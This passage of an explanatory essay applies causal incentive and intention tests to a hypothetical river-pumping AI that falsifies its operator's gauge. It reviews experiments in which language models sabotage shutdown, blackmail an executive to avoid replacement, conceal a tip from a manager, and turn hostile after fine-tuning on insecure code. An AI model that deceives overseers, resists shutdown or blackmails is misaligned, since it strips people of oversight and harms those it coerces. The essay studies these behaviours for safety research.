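The AI stops falsifying the gauge, because this no longer helps it and still risks discovery. But it pumps at the full rate, and the town runs short unless the operator stops the pumping. The same happens when $p$ is 0.2, where the ordinary AI would leave enough water in the river. The new objective removes the AI's reason to deceive the operator, but also its reason to keep the river high enough to satisfy her.

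Treating the river level itself as delicate wouldn't help. The designers would then score the AI as if the river were still healthy, so the AI would lose nothing by draining it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their method from training an agent to avoid influencing something or to keep it constant, as impact penalties try to do. Their agents have nothing to gain from influencing it, but may still do so by accident.

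The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage it. A river beside a data center that needs a lot of water is not stable in this sense, because the data center could damage it just by drawing water. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right places but survives if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They also compare stability and delicacy to safety and security in computing. Making someone type out a command before deleting their files helps prevent accidents but does nothing to stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives are meant for situations in which accidents are unlikely but deliberate influence could easily do harm.

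Their own experiment examines a case without stability. It uses an existing simulation in which a population of neural networks recommends articles to ten types of user. Users become more interested in whatever topics they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. From time to time, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. Under ordinary scoring, this replacement gradually favors recommenders that attract predictable users and make them more predictable.

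Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and tested three ways to estimate what those preferences would have been: freezing them at their starting values, applying a simple rule for how they would change, and simulating a recommender that chose at random. All three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary scoring, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often.

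Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't generally establish how much of an action's effect passes through a particular variable, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. Proving that something is stable remains an open problem.

### Treating people as agents

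In the river diagram, the operator is a chance node with a fixed 50% probability of shutting the AI down after a low reading. A real operator would change her behavior if the gauge kept showing a healthy river while the town complained. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an ordinary influence diagram includes only one decision-maker, while a *multi-agent influence diagram* gives other people, including adversaries, their own decisions and utilities.

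*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) combines these diagrams with interventions and counterfactuals into *causal games*. It also adds a node for each agent's policy, with arrows from whatever the agent considers when choosing it. If the river AI's best policy depends on how often the operator inspects, and her best policy depends on how often it lies, arrows run both ways between the two policies and form a loop, which arrows in a single-agent diagram cannot do.

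For example, suppose the operator can inspect the gauge each month. An inspection costs her 1 and always exposes a false reading, while missing one costs her 20. The AI gets 100 if it lies and she doesn't inspect, 0 if she catches it, and 90 if it draws less water. (These numbers are invented too.) If she always inspected, the AI would never lie and she would be wasting her time. If she never inspected, it would always lie. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone. Here, that happens when she inspects 10% of the time and it lies 5% of the time:

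$$100 \times (1 - 0.10) = 90 \qquad\qquad 20 \times 0.05 = 1$$

At these rates, lying is worth as much to the AI as drawing less water, and the operator loses as much by inspecting as she expects to lose by not inspecting.

Suppose a new tool halves the cost of an inspection. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between interventions that come after the agents have settled on their policies and interventions to which the agents can adapt. If neither side adapts, the AI still lies 5% of the time and the operator just saves money. If both adapt, then in the new equilibrium she still inspects 10% of the time, but the AI lies only 2.5% of the time, since $20 \times 0.025 = 0.5$. We would miss this change if we treated either of them as a fixed part of the environment.

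This distinction is more useful for studying opposition than a single-agent diagram, because it lets us ask whether an AI would change its behavior if people changed theirs. But games often have several equilibria, and an intervention may have different effects in each. Hammond and colleagues deal with this by asking whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, or in at least one. They also allow for agents that settle for a good enough result instead of the best.

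Their basic model assumes that all agents know the rules and payoffs of the game. But the operator may not know the river AI's goals, and the AI may not know how much she suspects. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) addresses such games, in which agents have beliefs about one another's beliefs.

### What the diagrams leave out

The results depend on drawing the correct arrows. Everitt and colleagues say that designers can often work these out from their choices about the system and its objective, but people's reactions are harder to list. Suppose the townspeople phone the operator when their taps run dry, and she shuts the AI down. The diagram then needs an arrow from the taps to shutdown, which completes a path to utility, so the AI may have a reason to control the taps or block the phone calls. A designer who forgot about the phone would wrongly conclude that no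 such incentive was possible.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for drawing part of an influence diagram automatically. It adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, and connects that node to the variable and its direct effects. This could help designers avoid some mistakes, but someone must first work out the causal graph. Everitt and colleagues also say that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

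Even a correct diagram can mislead if one variable stands in for another. Carey and colleagues warn that an agent with no incentive to control one variable may behave as if it had one, because it has an incentive to control a closely related variable. In the river example, the AI never has an incentive to control the taps. But when inspections are good, it has an incentive to control the river level, so it keeps the taps running almost as reliably as if it had been designed to.

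The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers one decision at a time, but choosing a whole policy at the start counts as one decision. Researchers can also analyze a single step by assuming a policy for the later steps. *MONA* (2025) uses the path criterion in this way to compare training methods. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent acts, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. An agent trained with MONA learns from the immediate reward and an approval score for each action, so its incentives stop at the current step. It would gain nothing from a false reading on Monday whose only benefit was to prevent a shutdown on Thursday. But it still has an incentive to control the approval score, so it could gain from a false reading that fooled the overseer giving the score.

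Incentives also describe optimal agents, so a trained AI may behave differently. An AI that never discovers it can write to the gauge has the same incentive as one that writes to it every day. Conversely, an AI might keep falsifying a gauge out of trained habit long after this stopped being its best option. The definition also requires the condition to hold for *every* optimal policy, so it can miss an incentive when policies tie. If $p$ is exactly 0.1, falsifying the gauge and drawing less water are both worth 90. Only an AI that draws less water depends on the river level, so by the definition there is no incentive to control the river, even though one of the two best policies protects it.

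Finally, the definition treats an incentive as either present or absent. In the river example, the AI would lose 47.5 points without control of the gauge reading when $p$ is 0.05, but the incentive would still count as present if the loss were a thousandth of a point. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows alone can't show which of two incentives is stronger. A designer who finds a path from an AI's decision through a person's behavior to its utility has found a possible incentive to influence that behavior, but needs to estimate the payoffs to tell whether the AI would put any effort into doing so.

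## Telling intended outcomes from side effects

A control incentive describes what an optimal AI would gain by influencing something, but it doesn't explain why a particular AI acted as it did. An operator who catches the river AI falsifying her gauge may want to know whether it wrote the false number to mislead her or whether her mistake was a by-product of something else it was doing.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose the operator would have seen a normal reading whatever the AI did. If leaving the gauge alone would then have served the AI just as well as falsifying it, the normal reading was part of the AI's reason for falsifying it.

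Other definitions exist, but *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls consensus on a formal definition of intention an open problem. It notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, call the attempt "the road to hell".

### The guarantee test

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To test whether Bob intended an outcome, they ask whether he would still light the fire if that outcome were going to happen anyway. If the insurer were going to pay him regardless, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed regardless, he would still light the fire for the money, so the loss of the car is a side effect, although he foresaw it. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, the test counts what Bob does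 purposely as intended, but not what he does only knowingly.

The test covers means as well as ends. In another example, a robot that has to fetch coffee needs to get beans, work the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot would not need to bring it about. It therefore intends every step, including staying switched on, even though its final goal is only coffee.

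At the river, suppose the operator would discover a false reading 5% of the time. Drawing at the full rate with a false reading is then worth 95 to the AI, and that is what it does. To apply the test, we guarantee one outcome at a time and see whether either honest option becomes worth at least 95:

| Guaranteed outcome | Full rate, gauge left alone | Reduced rate, gauge left alone | Does either reach 95? |
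|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90 | No |
| The gauge reads normal | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| The town's taps run dry | 50 | 90 | No |
| The river is low | 50 | 45 | No |

If a normal reading were guaranteed, the AI could draw water at the full rate and leave the gauge alone, with no risk of discovery. That guarantee is worth 100 to the AI, so the AI intended the normal reading. A guaranteed shortage in the town is worth nothing to it, so the shortage is a side effect. A guaranteed low river would leave the AI worse off, because an accurate gauge would show the low level.

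If the operator would discover a false reading 20% of the time, the AI draws at the reduced rate, which is worth 90. If the river were guaranteed to be healthy, the AI could draw at the full rate with an accurate gauge, which is worth 100. The AI therefore now intends the river to be healthy, though it still doesn't intend the town to have water.

### Several reasons, and luck

The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons for the same action. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice giving money to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends, and get the tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 5 (the numbers are invented), so giving is worth $12 - 5 = 7$. If she could have one of the benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still give. The simple test therefore implies that she intends none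 of the benefits, which can't be right.

So the refined test guarantees sets of outcomes. With any two of the benefits guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 8, which is more than 7. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. Donors also get the charity's newsletter, which we could add to any pair without changing the result. To exclude the newsletter, Ward and colleagues require the set to be *minimal*, meaning that it stops working if we remove anything from it. A pair works without the newsletter, so the newsletter remains a side effect.

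The next refinement deals with chance. A spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. On some days the signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and sails into the mines anyway. The spy wanted this but didn't intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he sent. An outcome is therefore intended in particular *settings*, meaning ways the chance events could turn out, and the set of settings must also be minimal.

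This slightly changes the answer in the river example. Half the time, the operator would have ignored a low reading, so the false normal reading gains the AI nothing. Guaranteeing a normal reading in only the other half of cases is enough to raise the expected score for honest pumping to 100. So the AI intends the normal reading only when the operator would have acted on a low one.

With both refinements, the central condition is

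$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ if the outcomes $Y$, in the settings $W$, came out as they do under $\pi$ and everything else came out as it would under $\hat{\pi}$.

Like a control incentive, an intended outcome requires a path of arrows from the decision through the outcome to utility. But a control incentive concerns optimal policies, whereas intention concerns the agent's own policy and beliefs. Suppose the river AI believes the operator would catch 5% of false readings, when she would really catch 20%. An optimal AI would protect the river, but this one falsifies the gauge, intending the reading to mislead her, because its mistaken belief makes that seem the better choice.

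### The earlier definition and the choice of alternatives

The test builds on a two-step definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The first step identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, using much the same guarantee. Under the second, the agent intends to bring about a particular value of such a variable if it considers that value possible and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

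Ward and colleagues object to the second step. They describe a video recommender that earns reward when a user watches. It earns the most from users who fall asleep with the app running, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. Because sleep is the best possible outcome for the system, the 2018 definition implies that it intends people to "watch" in their sleep and doesn't intend the watching it causes by showing addictive videos. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the system intends the watching it causes but not the watching in their sleep. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

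Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed part of the problem. They remark that it sounds strange to say someone who buys a lottery ticket "intends" to win the top prize, and that "hopes" would be better.

Both definitions leave open which alternatives to compare with the action, and this choice can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, save George, which wouldn't, or do nothing. He saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intended to save George but not to spare his shoes. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intended to spare his shoes.

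The same omission could hide the river AI's intention to mislead the operator. Suppose an investigator compares drawing at the full rate and falsifying the gauge only with drawing at the reduced rate. The gauge would have read normal at the reduced rate too, so guaranteeing a normal reading changes nothing, and the AI appears to have intended only to finish sooner. To detect the intention to mislead, the investigator must also consider drawing at the full rate and letting the gauge show it. The test should therefore include the alternative that differs from the real action only in being honest.

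### Taking a body apart

When an AI takes a woman's body apart for its carbon, the test gives the awkward answer that the AI doesn't intend her death. Even if she were certain to die anyway, leaving her alone would still bring the AI no carbon. The AI does intend to get the carbon, because a guaranteed supply from elsewhere would make leaving her alone just as good.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meet the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A lever would send it onto a loop of side track, where a man's body would stop it. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend his death. If the model has a single variable for both, that person intends his death. They think the single variable suits someone who can't imagine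 the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

This is the closeness problem in a formal setting, and the mathematics doesn't solve it. Since Ward and colleagues use the agent's own model, whether the AI intended a death would depend on how finely it distinguishes a dismantled body from a dead one, which is a poor basis for judging a killing.

"Unintended" is accurate, though, as a prediction of what the AI will do next. An AI that wants carbon would leave the woman alone if it could get carbon more easily from limestone. An AI that wants her dead, perhaps because she knows how to disable it, would ignore the limestone and try again if she survived. People could therefore stop the first AI by offering it limestone or another easy source of carbon, but this wouldn't work on the second.

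The answer is less awkward if we look beyond her death. The AI does intend her body to come apart, and it believes this will seriously harm her. Together, that intention and belief meet the conditions for Quinn's notion of direct agency, as McMahan later revised it. The guarantee test can identify what an AI means to do to someone, but whether this counts as direct agency also depends on what the AI believes the consequences will be.

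Nor does an unintended outcome have to be a blameless one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately, by how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative was costly:

$$\text{blame} = (\text{increase in probability}) \times \frac{N - \text{extra cost of the alternative}}{N}$$

A larger $N$ gives cost less weight. The AI's degree of blame for a shortage is 0.9 if the full rate makes the shortage certain, the reduced rate prevents it at an extra cost of 10, and $N$ is 100.

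### Inferring intention from behavior

An operator usually can't read an AI's beliefs or its utility function, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behavior. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed at the value the policy was producing, subject to the same rules about minimal sets.

The operator could rig the display to show a normal river level regardless of what the gauge or the AI sends it, and let the AI learn this. If the AI then stopped falsifying the gauge, its aim would have been to make the display look normal. In a simulation, she could also close a valve so that the town had no water whether or not the AI pumped. If the AI kept pumping, cutting off the town's water would not have been its reason.

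Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral definition agrees with the original one if the system chooses the best policy after every such change and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Fixing outcomes at the values a policy already produces does not change that policy's value, so an optimal system will switch only if the alternative has become at least as good, which is the original test. The second condition is needed for ties. If the operator could never discover a false reading, falsifying the gauge would be worth 100, and so would honest pumping with a guaranteed normal reading. An AI that kept its old policy in a tie would go on falsifying the gauge, and the behavioral test would miss its intention.

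Habits also fail to meet these conditions. An AI that learned in training to falsify the gauge, and does so regardless of the display, would show no intention on this test. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a more generous standard from the legal philosopher Duff, under which someone acts with an intention if they want an outcome, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This doesn't explicitly require planning, so an agent that has only learned which actions earn reward might qualify. The paper concedes that this may use the word "belief" too loosely, since such an agent has no model of what its actions can achieve.

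#### Game players and GPT-4

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied the behavioral test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When Ward and colleagues put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its behavior. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they could not feasibly have checked every minimal set of outcomes.

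They also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention. In another test, they gave it the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user toward "monkey" first and then moved on.

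One result looks wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what it was translating until the user named C-4, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have recognized the instructions all along, and the new wording shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

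The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A third prompt that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge could separate these effects. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, neither refusal would be evidence about what it had intended. The apple served as a similar control in the banana test, showing that not just any mention of fruit would stop the hints.

The river test needs the same care. If the AI learns that someone has rigged the display, it also learns that someone has been working on the gauge. It might then stop falsifying readings because it fears discovery, and the operator would learn little about why it falsified them before.

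#### A related test on newer models

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In a simulated firm, a trading system called Alpha has acted on a secret tip about a merger, and someone asks whether non-public information reached Alpha before the announcement. Some prompts stated that Amy, the manager who receives the answer, already knew about the tip, and others that she didn't. Like Ward and colleagues' work, this experiment tests whether the behavior depends on an outcome, but it does so by making the outcome impossible instead of guaranteeing it. When Amy already knows about the tip, she can't be kept ignorant of it.

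With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't already know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These are averages, and the wording of the question had a large effect. The differences were 59 and 25 points when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

It is less clear why the models concealed the tip. Shkolnikov told them that Alpha's objective was to maximize returns. If they concealed the tip for profit, this instruction should have reduced concealment when concealing would forfeit the gains. Instead, with positively phrased questions, it increased concealment by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen. When concealing preserved the gains, the increases were 12 and 9 points. This comparison was exploratory, and checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard.

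Shkolnikov also shows why one transcript is weak evidence. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can give a false answer even when it assigns the true one a higher probability. In a separate experiment with yes-or-no questions about a record in the prompt, wherever the settings allowed false answers, about one in five sampled answers was false. A reply that changes after an intervention may have changed by chance. Testers need to compare many samples, or the probabilities the model gives each answer.

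### A candidate definition of optimizing against someone

The guarantee test makes it possible to state more exactly what it means to optimize against a person. The following definition is constructed from the ideas above and does not come from any of these papers. An AI optimizes against a person by taking an action if:

1. she is trying to bring something about or to prevent it;
2. the AI intends, by the guarantee test, that her attempt should fail;
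3. if she changed her methods so that this action no longer defeated her, the AI would switch to another action that did, provided that one was available and worth the cost.

The falsified gauge meets all three conditions when discovery is unlikely. The operator is trying to stop the AI from draining the river. If her attempt were certain to fail, the AI could pump at the full rate without falsifying the gauge. If she sends a colleague to read the painted staff on Mondays, the AI slows the pumps on Sunday nights. The town's shortage fails the second condition, because the AI gains nothing from anyone's failure to get water.

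A harmful response to another agent doesn't show intent unless the second condition is also met. Hammond and colleagues describe two warehouse robots, one of which goes on patrol when it sees the other moving quickly. The patrol gets in the fast robot's way, and the fast robot loses its reward. But the patrolling robot acts only to get its own reward, and would have no reason to patrol if it were certain of getting it. So it obstructs the other robot in response to that robot's speed, but doesn't intend to obstruct it.

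The third condition excludes a system that defeats someone once but does not persist. If a model hides a fact in one answer but reveals it as soon as the user rephrases the question, an ordinary fix will work.

#### Deception and harm

Ward and colleagues had already defined deception causally in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They say an agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a falsehood that the agent itself doesn't believe. The river AI does this when it falsifies the gauge. But an AI that locked the operator out of the control room would be optimizing against her without causing any false belief. An AI can also deceive her without opposing her. Suppose she asks it to run a drill by sending her staff a false reading at an unannounced time, and it fools her as well. It has deceived her while helping her do what she was trying to do.

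Harm depends on how a person ends up, not on what the AI was aiming at. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues extend a causal model with a utility for each outcome and a default utility, below which an outcome counts as bad. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes a bad outcome for them when another action would have led to a better one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) states the causal part as a contrast. In the river case, drawing at the full rate rather than the reduced rate causes the taps to be dry rather than running. By this standard, the honest river AI harms the town although it opposes nobody. If heavy rain kept the taps running all month, an AI that falsified the gauge would oppose the operator without harming the town.

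The definitions of harm differ over what to compare. Suppose a farm upstream would have taken the water if the AI hadn't. On a simple comparison, the AI left the town no worse off. The definition by Beckers and colleagues lets us hold fixed that the farm took nothing, and the AI's pumping then counts as a cause of the shortage. Richens and colleagues object in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that this approach is too permissive, because an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful. They find that a stricter version of the definition is nearly the same as their own, except that it takes the worst case over all possible default actions and ignores outcomes above the default utility.

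#### Two counterexamples

The candidate definition is too broad to use as a test for misalignment. Suppose an AI that buys equipment for a factory is bidding against a hospital for the last pump on sale, which is worth 200 to the factory. The hospital bids 110, so the AI bids 120 and gains 80. If the hospital's bid were certain to fail, the AI could offer 1 and gain 199, so it intends the hospital's bid to fail. If the hospital raises its bid, the AI raises its own. All three conditions hold, yet the AI is doing what its owner asked in an ordinary auction.

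If we limited the definition to people who oversee the AI, it wouldn't cover an AI that sabotages a journalist's investigation. We can't use a diagram to decide whether the AI ought to leave an attempt alone, because that isn't a causal question.

The definition also covers too little, because of a flaw it inherits from the guarantee test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example, which they credit to Sander Beckers, of a student who values good grades at 10, a job at 10, and studying at -1. Good grades lead to the job. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job too and wouldn't need to study, so the grades form a minimal set by themselves. Guaranteeing only the job wouldn't stop her studying, and adding it to the grades would make the set larger than necessary. The definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Ward and colleagues' central condition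 gives the same result.

A hostile AI in the student's place might get 10 points for a low river and 10 for dry taps, and lose 1 for pumping. Pumping would then score 19. If a low river were guaranteed, the taps would dry out too, so the AI would score 20 without pumping and would not pump. If only dry taps were guaranteed, it would score 10 without pumping, so it would still pump. The test therefore classifies the dry taps as a side effect, even though the AI wants them for their own sake.

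Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy is to add a variable that separates the value of the means from the means itself, such as the student's sense of accomplishment at her grades. The townspeople at the river can separate the two outcomes in practice by building a tank, so that a low river no longer empties their taps. Suppose the AI can drain the tank, which subtracts a further 1 from the total value. Pumping alone is now worth 9, and pumping and draining the tank is worth 18. If dry taps were guaranteed, pumping alone would be worth 19, and the AI would have no reason to drain the tank. An AI that drains it therefore intends the taps to run dry. The AI wanted the same things before the tank existed, but the test could not then distinguish its hostility from a side effect.

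## What experiments and incidents show

An AI that resists shutdown only to finish its work should stop resisting once the work is done, while one that values staying on for its own sake should keep resisting. Researchers can test for this difference in language models by varying what the model would lose if shut down and seeing whether its behavior changes. Incidents are harder to interpret because nobody controls the conditions, so investigators must rely on records of what the AI did and what it wrote while deciding.

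Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with AI systems treating people as means or obstacles while pursuing an assigned task. Two experiments fit this pattern less well. In one, models blackmailed people even though their replacement threatened none of their goals. In the other, a model expressed hostility to people when it had nothing to gain.

### Shutdown before the task is finished

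In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, tested whether language models would accept shutdown partway through a task. Each model was asked to solve a series of simple math problems, running a command to fetch each one. After a few problems, the model received a warning that fetching the next one would shut down its machine. If the model still answered later problems, Palisade counted this as resistance.

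Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown to complete their task. Both the wording and the position of the instructions made a large difference. To the researchers' surprise, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

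An earlier Palisade post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes how the team strengthened its shutdown instruction. They first asked the model to please allow the shutdown even if it hadn't finished, then told it that it must allow it, and finally added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

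Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, repeated a version of the test at Google DeepMind. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
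| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No precedence instruction, but shutdown comes after Gemini submits its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

The 7% figure is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately ran the command. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything else as a failure to comply, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. A model that saved its answers first would also have failed Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, so the other 93% of runs weren't necessarily sabotage.

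The last condition comes closest to the guarantee test for intention. Once Gemini had submitted its answers, shutdown could no longer stop it from finishing, and it accepted shutdown every time. This suggests that it had resisted in order to finish the task. The condition that threatened to wipe the model provides the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because a model that valued its own existence would have had the most to lose there.

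A perfect score doesn't rule out rare resistance, since a model that never resists in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. The precedence instruction also told Gemini to keep running the command, because in some runs it had stopped doing anything, apparently in an attempt to comply. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore reflect clearer directions rather than a change in priorities. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that models may have a mild preference for survival that strong instructions override.

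Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mainly trying to complete their task, and say they never claimed otherwise. But they disagree about the remedy, because the precedence instruction did not end resistance in their own tests. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their setup, they worked less well than the prompts Rajamanoharan and Nanda had used. A safeguard that depends this much on wording would be hard to rely on in a new situation.

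*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. It questions whether existing evidence supports the second, stronger claim. It also suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models Palisade tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

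#### Whether the motive has to last

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have an instrumental reason to stay on. It may recognize that shutdown would hinder its task but give the instruction more weight. One of the post's authors replied that the results fit a narrow kind of instrumental reasoning, which applies when shutdown would interrupt a model's current task. The results gave no evidence that training had instilled a general tendency toward self-preservation that would carry over to other situations.

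The commenter answered that instrumental convergence never required a lasting goal. If a system received a different goal in every session and worked out each time that shutdown would get in the way, it would resist shutdown as regularly as a system with one permanent goal.

The author thinks the difference still matters, because developers who can set a model's goal in each session can also add a rule that shutdown comes first. The commenter doubts that they could add enough rules. An instruction to accept shutdown wouldn't stop a model from reporting its user to the government, for example, and nobody can list every harmful method in a prompt. The shutdown tests don't settle this, because they examine one kind of interference at a time.

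### Replacement by a model with the same goals

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tried to separate the effects of a goal conflict from those of a threat to the model. In its best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company. The emails show that an executive plans to replace the model with another AI and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him.

In one version, the model had no explicit goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. Anthropic also tested a conflict of goals without any threat of replacement, and models leaked confidential documents in some of those runs. A threat of replacement or a conflict of goals was therefore enough on its own to produce harmful behavior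 in some models.

Blackmail is harder to explain as a means to an assigned goal when the model is being replaced by an identical successor, which would do the same work at least as well. A model that blackmails anyway seems to value its own continuation, just as an AI that kept pumping water from a river with no machines to cool would seem to want the river low.

But the guarantee about the successor's priorities works only if the model believes it. Some models wrote that they could not verify it, or that the executive's affair made him untrustworthy. These models may still have seen replacement as a threat to the company's interests. Others hardly considered the successor and reasoned that shutting them down must be bad because they had served the company well. A few simply stated that self-preservation was critical, or invented ethical rules that permitted it. Anthropic thought the cause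 was probably a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

Gemini complied when Rajamanoharan and Nanda threatened to wipe it, but this doesn't contradict the result above because the situations differed. Gemini had an order to put shutdown first and only a trivial task to abandon, while Anthropic's models had no such order and found both a threat and an obvious way to stop it in their inbox. An experiment that added the order to the blackmail scenario and changed nothing else would test whether the instruction explains the difference. When Anthropic added warnings against harmful conduct, the blackmail continued in some runs, but a general warning is weaker than an order to accept replacement.

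The blackmail in this scenario is opposition, whether the executive is described as an obstacle or as a means. He is an obstacle because the model would do better if nobody had planned to replace it, and it doesn't need anyone to learn about the affair if he backs down. He is also a means, because the blackmail works by getting him to cancel his own plan.

### Hostility with nothing to gain

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gives users code with security flaws without telling them about the flaws. The trained model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions.

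An AI that wanted to take control would have good reason not to tell a stranger. The statements don't seem to serve any goal, and the people who read them weren't in the model's way. Of the four relations, then, only hostility might apply, but a model that answers one question and stops has little opportunity to pursue harm.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant in these examples wrote the same kind of code, but the trained model did not become hostile, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to imitate an assistant that wishes its users harm, and that the model continued to do so in other conversations. Another model was trained to write insecure code only when a particular trigger was present, and it was hostile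 mainly when the trigger appeared.

To find out whether such a model pursues harm, researchers could give it tools and design the test so that its first attempt can fail. A model that gives a user bad medical advice could injure them even if it is only continuing a pattern. If it noticed that a pharmacist had corrected the advice and then looked for another way to injure the same user, that would be much stronger evidence that it pursues harm.

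### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An AI can also cause harm without pursuing any goal steadily enough for "means" or "obstacle" to apply. The *hot mess theory* of Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggests that behavior tends to become less coherent as systems become more intelligent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) turns this into a measurement by dividing a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

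Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake, and variance is a tendency to make different mistakes on different attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total that comes from variance. Suppose the true river level is 10, and three AIs report it many times (the numbers are invented):

| Reports | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
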